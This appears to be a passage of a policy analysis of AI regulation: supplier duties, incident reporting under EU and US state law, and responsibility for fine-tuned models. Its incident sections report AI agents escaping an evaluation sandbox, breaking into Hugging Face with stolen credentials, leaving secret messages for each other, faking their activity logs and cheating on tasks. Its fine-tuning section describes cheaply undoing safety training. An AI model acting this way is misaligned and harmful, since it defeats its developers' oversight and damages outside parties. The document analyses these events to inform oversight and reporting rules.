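The same duties apply to the company that develops the AI and the company that builds a service on it. The triage firm clearly owes these duties. It is less clear whether the laboratory does, since it supplies a general model that becomes high-impact only when someone puts it to medical use. A hospital that only uses the finished product is a user and owes none of them. Human supervision is therefore the main weakness of the Korean division, because the firm must arrange for people to supervise the AI, but the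 people who could catch a bad rating work for the hospital.

The ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order the operator to correct it. An operator that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, but the Act sets no direct fine for failing to write a risk plan. The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year for fines and said it would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights. The first fines can therefore come no earlier than late January 2027. Korea's duties are binding but very weakly enforced for now, and the EU's much larger penalties are for duties that have not yet taken effect.

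### What the laboratory tells the software firm

All three laws depend on suppliers passing information to their customers. In the EU, the laboratory's duty to do this has applied since August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that Article 53(1)(b) requires the laboratory to give firms that plan to build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act. Some open-source models are exempt.

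Annex XII sets the minimum information required about a model. Its opening items, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Annex XII*, include the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, the uses its owner allows, its release date, and how it works with other software. The annex also covers the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the technical means of integration, and the type and origin of the training data.

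This would help the software firm connect the model to its product, but it would not show how well the model recognises an unusual heart attack. The general duty to explain the model's limits may require the laboratory to share that information if it has it. A laboratory that has never tested its model on triage won't have it, and the Act does not require it to test every possible use. Schnurr accepts that the standard documentation for general-purpose models is only a starting point, and that firms building high-risk systems may need more.

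Schnurr lists what else a supplier might share for each of the firm's duties. For risk management, this includes the risks the supplier has found, how it tested for them and what it did about them. For data quality, it includes gaps in the data and the results of bias tests. For accuracy, it includes what makes performance worse and how much performance varies between settings. Suppliers may regard some of this as commercially sensitive, and details of security weaknesses could help an attacker. Schnurr therefore proposes publishing general facts, sharing sensitive ones in confidence, and sending the most sensitive to a regulator or a trusted third party. Under the last option, the software firm would have to rely on someone else's assurance about a fault it cannot examine. Article 25(4) also does not clearly allow a supplier to meet its duty by informing a regulator instead of its customer.

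Most evidence on what developers disclose is about what they publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored leading companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their main models. The average was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies revealed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models after release. New criteria and newly added companies may explain part of the fall, and a business customer may learn more in private than the public does. But the provider of a high-risk system especially needs its supplier's help with training data, because it cannot reconstruct the data by testing the model.

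The software firm then writes instructions for the hospital, covering the product's purpose, accuracy, and known dangers, and how staff should supervise it. The quality of these instructions is limited by what the firm knows. The EU could usefully copy a modest rule from Colorado's new law. A developer that withholds information a deployer needs for its notices to consumers must say so, which at least lets the deployer know that something is missing.

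### Logs and warnings that come back

The hospital also has to inform the companies that can fix the product. It monitors the ratings and tells the software firm about problems. The firm must do its own monitoring after the sale, using data from hospitals and other sources, to decide whether the product needs correcting.

Investigators often cannot trace an error past the laboratory's API. If the product gives a woman with a heart attack a low rating, the hospital's log will contain what the nurse typed and the rating the product returned. The software firm's log will contain its request to the model and the model's answer. The laboratory's own records may show which version of the model answered and whether a filter altered the request. Schnurr points out that the provider of a high-risk system typically has no access to logs at that level, and that the Act requires it to keep only the logs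 it controls. An investigator might therefore be able to establish what the model answered, but not why it had answered differently the week before.

A related gap arises when several customers share a fault. The laboratory may hear from a bank or another software firm that its latest update handles dates badly before the triage firm notices that the product misreads how long a patient has had chest pain. The triage firm cannot request a warning about a fault it doesn't know exists, so the laboratory must warn it unprompted. Schnurr recommends that contracts provide for both requests and unprompted warnings.

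He also recommends that information flow up to the supplier, for example when a high-risk system reveals a fault in the model behind it. Article 25(4) covers the help that suppliers give the high-risk provider but unfortunately does not expressly require the provider to help them in return. The provider has a commercial reason to complain about a faulty model, but it may prefer to add its own workaround without reporting the fault.

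### Suppliers without a contract

The Omnibus added AI models by name to the list of supplies covered by Article 25(4), the rule on written agreements between a high-risk provider and its suppliers. It also introduced fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking the rule.

Schnurr's paper, which predates these changes, shows why such agreements will often be difficult. A firm that builds a hiring tool on Microsoft's Copilot, which runs on a model from OpenAI, has a contract with Microsoft but perhaps none with OpenAI. Agents make such agreements harder. A financial adviser product may combine separate agents for analysing data, planning trades, carrying them out and checking risk, each with its own model. It may also consult a search engine while it runs, and the search company may not know that it is part of a high-risk system.

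Schnurr proposes that the duty should apply only to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. Those suppliers would then get what they need from their own suppliers, so the hiring firm would ask Microsoft and Microsoft would ask OpenAI. This is more practical than requiring the firm to find and negotiate with every company behind its product. But as Schnurr acknowledges, the Act specifies almost nothing about what OpenAI would owe Microsoft. If Microsoft had not secured the right to ask, the hiring firm would get an incomplete answer and still have to comply. The proposal therefore works only if each supplier is also required to obtain the information from its own suppliers.

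Schnurr would also let suppliers exclude high-risk uses in their terms, unless their conduct shows that they knew of such a use and accepted it. He reasons that a company selling a general tool should not take on the duties of everyone who builds on it, and that suppliers facing unlimited demands might refuse to serve medicine at all. But exclusion could become standard. Under the draft guidelines that Mayer Brown describes, a provider that markets a general-purpose system broadly without ruling out high-risk uses would count as the provider of a high-risk system, so large developers would already have a strong reason to rule them out. If exclusion also ended the duty to help, small firms might be able to use a leading model in high-risk products only under an expensive special contract. Schnurr's corporate supporters would benefit from both limits.

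Integrators have complained about this imbalance since before the Act passed. Agence Europe (2023) reported that in November 2023 some thirty organisations from Europe's digital industry asked lawmakers to focus on information sharing and compliance support along the chain. Schnurr says firms are already asking their suppliers what they will provide, and accepts that differences in power and knowledge may prevent a fair agreement.

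The complaint is strongest where the integrator cannot discover the facts itself, as with training data, logs on the laboratory's servers and changes to the model. It is weaker for accuracy, because the software firm chose to sell a product for emergency departments and can test the finished product on thousands of past cases without knowing how the laboratory trained the model. If the model performs badly and the laboratory will not explain why, the firm can try another model or decide not to sell. That choice is uncomfortable, but a patient should not bear the risk because two companies could not agree on a contract.

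The new fines may not help the weaker company much, because the duty to reach a written agreement falls on both parties. A laboratory that refuses to negotiate may leave its customer in breach too. A regulator could take the refusal into account, but a small firm will not want to depend on that. The Act allows the AI Office to publish voluntary model terms for these contracts. They would give a small firm a recognised minimum to ask for, although a laboratory could still reject them.

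## Reporting incidents to the authorities

If a hospital cannot find out from its suppliers why a rating was wrong, it can still report the incident to an authority, and so can the suppliers. Few laws required such reports until recently. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025. The three US state laws came later.

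### What each end of the chain can see

If a woman whom the product rated as able to wait has a heart attack in the waiting room, the hospital learns of it, but the laboratory does not unless someone tells it. A single hospital, however, sees too few cases to recognise a small fault. Suppose a model update raises the number of heart attacks the product misses at each hospital from two a year to three. A hospital that averages two could easily see none one year and four the next, so a third would not alarm its staff. Across 1,000 hospitals, the total would rise from 2,000 to 3,000, and chance would rarely move a total that size by more than 100. Only the hospitals' reports could reveal this rise, because the laboratory's records do not show what happened to the patients.

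Developers see events that no deployer could report, such as a model breaking out of its test environment before release. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) add that companies may be reluctant to disclose serious failures, and that reports can help settle disputes about which dangers are real.

### Who must report, to whom and how fast

The first four rows below give the deadlines for developers of the most capable models, as METR sets them out. The last two rows come from the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems.

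| Rule | Who reports what | To whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers report critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent risk | 1 January 2027 |
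| Illinois, SB 315 | Same | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent risk | 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Providers of models with systemic risk report serious incidents | AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 2 August 2025, enforceable a year later |
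| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents | National market surveillance authority | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | In practice, 2 December 2027 for listed uses |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems report serious incidents | The provider first, then the authority | Immediately | 2 December 2027 for listed uses |

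New York and Illinois will receive reports sooner than California, but about the same events, because all three states define a critical safety incident identically. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. The EU's Code requires an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with the root cause and the chain of events within 60 days of the resolution.

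No federal law fills the gaps between state laws. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states also require companies to notify people after certain breaches of personal data. Neither requirement applies when a model behaves alarmingly in a test without exposing data or affecting investors.

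### Reports on high-risk systems

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). Companies have complained that the Act leaves many of the terms vague or undefined.

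Suppose the triage product is not a medical device, and a patient dies on 1 March 2028 after the product gives her a low rating. On 3 March, the hospital realises that the rating may have delayed her treatment and tells the software firm, as Article 26 requires. The hospital must also tell the authority. The firm must report the death to the authority as soon as it suspects a causal link, and no later than 13 March. Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the firm can send an incomplete report first and must then investigate and take corrective action. Before it informs the authority, the firm may not alter the product in a way that would make the cause harder to establish.

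Draft guidelines from the European Commission (2025) treat a malfunction as a cause of harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The firm and the doctors therefore need each other to write a good report, because the firm can reconstruct the rating, but only the doctors can judge whether the woman would have lived if someone had seen her an hour earlier.

If the product is a medical device, the Act requires the firm to report only infringements of fundamental rights under Article 73. Deaths fall under the reporting rules for medical devices, which already apply. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the deployers' duties, but both depend on the classification of systems as high-risk, so in practice they start to apply at the same time.

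A definition based on separate events can miss harm that accumulates across them. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* gives the example of a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers split their work into innocuous-looking tasks for Claude. No single task would clearly have been reportable under the draft guidelines. Similarly, if a product causes one extra missed heart attack at each of 1,000 hospitals, each death is serious enough to report, but nobody will report it unless someone connects it with the product.

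### How OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems

The best-documented test of these definitions began as an internal evaluation of how well OpenAI's models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only route out was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in, using stolen credentials among other methods.

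According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the research groups METR and Redwood Research later found that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. The groups also found that about 1,200 agents had discovered the message board and 700 had joined the attack.

The main events of 2026 were:

- Late May: OpenAI saw models escaping their sandbox and let the evaluation continue, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.
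- June and July: The agents gained internet access and attacked Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the breach.
- 21 July: OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.
- 10 August: A California official told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.
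- Late August: OpenAI published a technical report, and the outside investigators published theirs.

### Whether state law required a report

Only California's law was in force. It covers four categories of critical safety incident, and it applies only if the models were above the compute threshold. Arnold and Llerena rule out three of the categories because they require harm. The first covers death or bodily injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights, or from their theft or alteration. The second covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The third covers loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI had lost some control of its agents, but nobody was hurt.

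The fourth category applies when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the deception element was uncertain. The agents had bypassed restrictions and used stolen answers, but they might have just tried every available way to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had hidden their actions. The finding about faked logs makes this element much easier to meet, because falsifying a record that the developer uses to monitor a model is a natural example of deceiving the developer.

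The exception for evaluations probably does not apply, because it covers only tests designed to elicit the deception itself, and OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking inside a sandbox. Arnold and Llerena also think the incident arguably falls outside the exception. KQED goes too far in stating that the law expressly excludes this kind of test.

They see the link to catastrophic risk as the hardest element. A break-in with limited financial damage and no injuries is far from 50 deaths, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk a little. However, hundreds of agents cooperated, used an unknown flaw and interfered with their own logs, and an attack on a power grid might need the same skills. Whether the increase in risk is "material" is a judgement, and the statute gives no measure for it.

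Arnold and Llerena conclude that reporting was arguably not required. That was a fair conclusion in July, but the case for a duty to report became stronger once the investigators had published. The California official's statement of 10 August came before then, so it is weak evidence about how the law applies to the facts now known. The larger problem is that a developer can't know whether to report until it knows whether its model was deceptive and what that implies about catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that reports are supposed to produce that kind of information.

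### Whether EU law required one

OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, think the attack fits the AI Act's definition of a serious incident poorly, because it caused no death, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. KQED reported in July that it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data about Hugging Face's customers. If they took personal data, the attack might count as an infringement of fundamental rights. The Commission has also said, in non-binding guidance, that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI signed the Code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious breaches.

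In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters separately objects that the Act's exclusion for research and testing probably puts the incident outside the reporting rules. OpenAI has said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether the EU should update the Act to cover models in testing.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue instead, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, that the Act did require a report on this incident but may not require one on future incidents. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement supports their argument because, if the model was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI owed duties as its provider, and Article 55 does not limit those duties to incidents that involve customers. The agents also attacked a real company, which is hard to describe as testing. The argument for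 a duty to report would be much weaker if a future escape involved only an unreleased model and did less damage.

The dispute matters less in Europe than in California because the AI Office can demand information even if the first report was voluntary. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding that the documents they had volunteered about their incidents were insufficient. According to Uuk, by late November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. These powers help only after the Office learns that an incident has occurred.

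### The German wiki and "without undue delay"

The Act sets no number of days for model providers, but requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A second OpenAI incident shows how hard this requirement is to apply.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring of 2026. They wrote about 18,000 posts and passed messages to one another there. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Reuters found that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks. The Commission later confirmed receiving an incident report but would not say when OpenAI had sent it.

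Outsiders cannot tell whether the report was late without that date and the date on which OpenAI learned of the incident. If its leaders found out on 10 August, a report on 12 August would have been prompt, even though the agents had acted months earlier. A report on 5 September would have come 26 days after they found out, well beyond the Code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches and its 15-day limit for serious harm.

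It is uncertain whether either limit applied. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. The Next Web observes that there is no obvious reporting deadline when a model behaves in unintended ways but causes no concrete damage. The filing shows that OpenAI thought a report was wise, but not whether the law required one.

By contrast, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on an incident known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported, so in practice the developer makes the first decision about what to report to the authorities.

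A deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware of an incident also favours a developer that does not look for incidents. OpenAI's monitoring missed the wiki, so on this reading the delay before the researchers found it would not count against the company. The Commission could require each report to state when the company first had reason to suspect an incident and who noticed it. If someone outside the company noticed it, the Commission could then ask why the company's own monitoring had missed it.

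A report also has to reach someone who can act on it. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. Sending a short first notice to an official recipient would have avoided both problems.

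### Reporting before anyone is hurt

Most proposals for reform would require reports of dangerous events before they cause serious harm. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of anything likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, including unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Any deception or loss of control would have to be reported, but an event could qualify without either. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends covering near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

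Such a rule might have made OpenAI report the warning signs from May. If the company saw the first escape on 31 May, a 15-day deadline would have required a report by 15 June, 11 days before the period that the outside investigators examined, which began on 26 June. California's emergency office could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the test, and it might not have understood the danger. But OpenAI would have had to describe the escape to an outsider while it could still improve the sandbox.

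OpenAI opposed California's SB 53 but has since asked the state to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. A bill in Congress would require companies to report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight.

Too many reports could make an incident reporting system useless. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If a laboratory ran 100,000 difficult tasks a day and models tried to cheat on 1% of them, a duty to report each attempt would produce 1,000 reports a day, and the few that mattered would be easy to overlook. California's emergency office has said that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

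A narrower list of events would avoid most of this. A developer could report each case in which a model leaves the environment meant to contain it, enters someone else's systems or falsifies its logs, and only count cases of ordinary cheating. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency adjust the list by regulation, because some events will become less informative once researchers understand them. They would also keep the first report simple and reserve detailed disclosures for narrower categories.

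### Periodic reports on unreleased models

Periodic reports would suit ordinary cases. They would also inform governments about the models that companies use internally, which are often more capable than the public versions and may run with fewer safeguards. METR and other evaluators argue that a regular schedule saves time and removes the pressure to rush assessments before a release.

SB 53 already requires summaries of internal risk assessments, but it sets no minimum for the assessments themselves. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to assess less if they must report only what their assessments find. A better rule would specify some of what companies must report, such as the number of escapes, the most serious one, and any change in the model's ability to attack computer networks. A company with nothing to report would then have to say so, and could face a penalty if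 that statement was false.

Periodic reports are too slow for emergencies. If a model escaped on 1 July and the next report was due on 30 September, the government might not hear of it for 91 days. Where a full report would interrupt the response, Arnold and Llerena would require a simple notice first and the details later. This seems right for the Hugging Face attack, because the engineers trying to stop it had more urgent work than writing a report.

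### Powers to investigate

A developer may leave embarrassing facts out of its report. Arnold and Llerena list what they would want to know about the Hugging Face incident, including how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the models had, whether there had been earlier warnings, how long detection took, and when OpenAI alerted those affected. An authority will not always know which facts it needs until it reads the first report, so it needs the power to ask for more.

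The outside investigators could examine the agents' behaviour closely, but only for the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI set that limit although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess the relevant safeguards or how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the failures, so they said little about the company's conduct.

GovAI therefore wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and rules on what data developers must preserve. Preservation matters especially when agents can falsify logs, since investigators need a separate record to check the logs against. Developers would also have to plan how to fix the failures, and someone would check that they had fixed them. California's attorney general has opened his own investigation of the hack, but an investigation that starts after news coverage may come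 too late to recover data that the company routinely deletes.

### What deployers can report

The proposals above would improve incident reports from laboratories but do little to improve the hospital's. METR notes that the EU's Code requires each developer to tell deployers and users how to report incidents to it. The Code does not require a hospital to make these reports. SB 53 lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the state, but a hospital's ordinary errors would rarely qualify.

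Rules for medical devices go further. In the United States, a hospital must tell the Food and Drug Administration and the manufacturer within ten working days about any death that a device may have caused or contributed to. It must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must normally report to the agency within 30 days, or within five working days in certain urgent cases. The hospital describes what happened to the patient, and the manufacturer can compare that with reports from elsewhere.

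Reporting AI incidents takes one more step, because the manufacturer of a triage product may depend on an AI laboratory. The law should therefore require the warnings that Schnurr recommends between suppliers and their customers. A hospital that uses a general assistant for triage may have no device manufacturer to tell, so it needs a direct channel to the laboratory.

Deployers also need to know about security breaches at their suppliers. Sharma's *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence* describes an attack in May on TanStack, a library of open-source software. The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 software packages. OpenAI later said that the attack had affected two employees' devices and that some credentials had been stolen, but that it had found no evidence of access to customers' data. A hospital several steps down the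 supply chain could not have established any of this itself.

### Self-incrimination and secrecy

A company that reports an incident may be handing evidence to the authority that could fine it. The Commission's reporting template states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the reported facts can still be damaging. In the United States, a corporation cannot invoke the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, although its employees can invoke it for themselves. The stronger objection is therefore the practical one that companies will learn to stay silent if only those that report incidents are investigated.

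Suppose reporting an incident would lead to an investigation that costs a developer $5 million, while hiding it carries a 20% chance of a $1 million penalty. Hiding it then has an expected cost of $200,000. Larger penalties, better detection, or less costly reporting would strengthen the incentive to report. GovAI proposes testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which reduce the legal consequences for companies that report early and candidly.

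Aviation has long used this approach. Aircraft manufacturers and airlines must report certain failures to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, controllers and mechanics can also report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, which removes their names. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. An AI rule could similarly protect a developer that promptly reports an escape, but not one that falsifies the report or ignores an earlier warning. The comparison has limits because a pilot risks losing a licence, while an AI company may also worry about its share price and lawsuits from those it harmed.

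A report on the Hugging Face attack might describe an unfixed software flaw, and a criminal who obtained the report could repeat the attack. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law. Officials may send them to the governor, the Legislature, the federal government and relevant state agencies, but must first strongly consider trade secrets and security. Even these recipients may get redacted versions (CalMatters, 2025).

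Some confidentiality is necessary, and the first notice can omit the technical details of an unfixed flaw. But Arnold and Llerena object to state restrictions on sharing what officials learn about companies' internal use of AI, because the federal government will usually be better placed to handle a threat to national security. They also say that outside experts, including employees of rival laboratories, asked many of the best questions about the Hugging Face attack within days of its disclosure. Once OpenAI had fixed the flaw, there was much less reason to keep the technical account secret. Other laboratories may use similar services to fetch software packages, and without a published account each would have to find the weakness itself.

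## Modified models and openly released models

A laboratory tests and documents the model it releases, but the companies that use the model often change it. If the software firm fine-tunes the model on old triage records, the hospital depends on a version that the laboratory has never tested. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards altogether. The law then has to assign responsibility for the new risk to the firm that changed the model, the laboratory that trained it, or both.

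### How a later change raises the risk

A modification can make a model more dangerous by weakening its safeguards or adding to its abilities, even if the modifier intends neither. Williams and colleagues cite studies in which researchers cheaply undid a model's safety training while keeping most of its abilities. They also describe a 2023 experiment by Qi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning models on common, harmless data could be enough to weaken their safety training. The experiment included both open models and models available only through an API. The software firm could therefore lose some of the laboratory's safeguards just by fine-tuning the model on triage notes.

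Later research has found the same problem in more kinds of model and has begun to explain it. According to one explanation, reviewed in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), safety training changes a model only superficially, so further training easily moves it back towards the behaviour it learned in pre-training, which used far more data. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites evidence of a broader effect, in which training on one narrow task makes a model misbehave on others.

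In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), a study of three models that process sound, fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from less than 10% to as much as 87%. An ordinary firm's data would probably do less damage, because 87% was the worst result and the researchers had filtered the recordings instead of using a typical sample. But a firm still has to test its model again after fine-tuning, because harmless-looking data do not guarantee that the model is still safe.

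Modifiers can also add abilities cheaply. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues studied improvements such as teaching a model to use a search engine, or having it write several answers and choose the best. They estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same gain as each improvement. According to Williams and colleagues, most of the improvements matched more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and many matched more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would perform on the benchmark used to measure the gain like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold for a frontier model. These results are for older models, and developers now make many such improvements before release, so modifiers may have less left to gain.

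Removing a model's safeguards is probably easier than adding new capabilities. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models*, written for the European Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) observe that it is much harder to add skills or knowledge to a model than to remove them. A model's habit of refusing dangerous requests is also learned, so a small amount of training may be enough to remove it.

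There is less evidence of actual harm. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases in which a modified model harmed someone, perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm. Modified image generators have made it easier to produce realistic fake pictures of real people, but nobody knows how many of the fakes in the news came from them.

### The Commission's one-third test

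Under the EU's AI Act, fine-tuning can turn one model into another, but the Act does not define when this happens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a downstream developer as the provider of a modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main sign of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Article 25(1) of the Act deals separately with changes to high-risk systems.

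For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations. A firm that fine-tunes the model with 1% of the original compute uses 3 × 10^23 operations, about 3% of the threshold. With that much training, or much less, the firm could remove every refusal about biological weapons, and the test would not detect that anything important had changed.

Compute is only an indication, and the law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that other factors could also make a change significant. Since the test explicitly mentions systemic risk, the European Commission could argue that removing safeguards is a significant change even if it took very little compute. But in its published answers to common questions, the Commission tells companies that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third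 of the original model's training compute. A firm that relied on that answer could fairly complain if the Commission later took the stricter view.

Many laboratories keep their training compute secret. If a modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute one of the EU's existing thresholds. The modifier's own compute is then compared with a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP if it is any other general-purpose model.

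| Original training compute | Does the modifier know it? | Line for becoming a provider | Modification using 1% of the original compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 (systemic risk) | Yes | 10^25 | 3 × 10^23, about 33 times below the line |
| 3 × 10^25 (systemic risk) | No | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^23, about 11 times below |
| 6 × 10^24 (no systemic risk) | Yes | 2 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^22, about 33 times below |
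| 6 × 10^24 (no systemic risk) | No | 3.3 × 10^22 | 6 × 10^22, nearly twice the line |

The last row is odd. A firm that makes a small change to a less powerful model can become a provider because the laboratory kept the model's training compute secret, while a firm that makes the same proportional change to a more dangerous model does not. A firm that doesn't know the original compute should try hard to estimate it.

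The Commission gives several reasons for its threshold. EU product law treats a product as new only after important changes, and the Commission does not want every firm that adapts a model to take on a provider's duties. A modification above the threshold probably uses a lot of new data, so it makes sense to require a copyright policy and a summary of that data. If the original model has systemic risk, its provider cannot reasonably foresee what such a large change will do. The threshold is a fraction of the original model's compute because fine-tuning a larger model on the same data takes more operations.

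These are good reasons to treat a very large modification as a new model, but they do not show that smaller modifications are safe. The Commission accepts that few modifications may meet the threshold today and calls the test "primarily forward-looking". It expects more firms to meet the threshold as they use more compute for modifications.

A firm that crosses the threshold has limited duties if the original model does not have systemic risk. It must document its own change and the data it added, but not the rest of the model. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The firm must then notify the Commission and take on the same safety duties as a frontier laboratory.

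Orrick notes that the guidelines leave open whether successive changes add up. For example, a firm might modify the 3 × 10^25 model four times, using 3 × 10^24 operations each time. No single round reaches 10^25, but together they use 1.2 × 10^25. A similar gap affects models just below the threshold for systemic risk. If a laboratory trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another firm adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total of 1.05 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold. But the addition is less than a third of the original, so the one-third test alone would not make the second firm the provider of the more powerful model.

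It can also be unclear who modified the model. The test covers only downstream developers. Further training by the laboratory, or on its behalf, always counts as part of the original model's life cycle, according to *EU Commission* (2025), Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines. If the software firm supplies triage records and the laboratory runs the fine-tuning on its own computers, either could count as the modifier. The Commission decides case by case and takes into account who controls the model's weights, which in this example points to the laboratory.

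The test also depends on figures that outsiders cannot easily check. In November 2026, several policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell sent EU leaders an open letter, which Uuk summarises. They warned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as compute use. A modifier's status is even harder to verify because it depends on figures from two companies.

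The Commission does not appear to have revised the test in 2026. Mayer Brown dates the guidelines to both 28 April and 18 July 2026, but its description matches the July 2025 text.

### Measuring the change itself

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest measuring how differently the modified model behaves from the original. One method is to give both versions the same multiple-choice questions and compare the probabilities they assign to each answer. The score is κ = (o − e) / (1 − e), where o is the two versions' observed agreement and e is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. A score of 1 means they always choose the same answer with complete confidence, and 0 means they agree no more than independent models would.

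Suppose each version assigns an average probability of 80% to the right answer on four-option questions. Independent models would then have an expected agreement of about 0.65. If the observed agreement is 0.90, κ is about 0.71. A regulator could treat the modified version as a new model if κ fell below a chosen value.

The result depends heavily on the questions. A model that has lost its safeguards may still answer questions about history and chemistry as it did before, and so score close to 1. The questions would have to include dangerous requests, or the method would have the same weakness as counting compute. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that testing every modified model would be moderately burdensome. They therefore propose experiments to find out which easier-to-measure signs, such as compute or the amount of data, predict changes in behaviour for common kinds of modification. Such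 experiments would also help check the Commission's figure of one third, since its guidelines rely on an expectation about large changes and cite no measurements.

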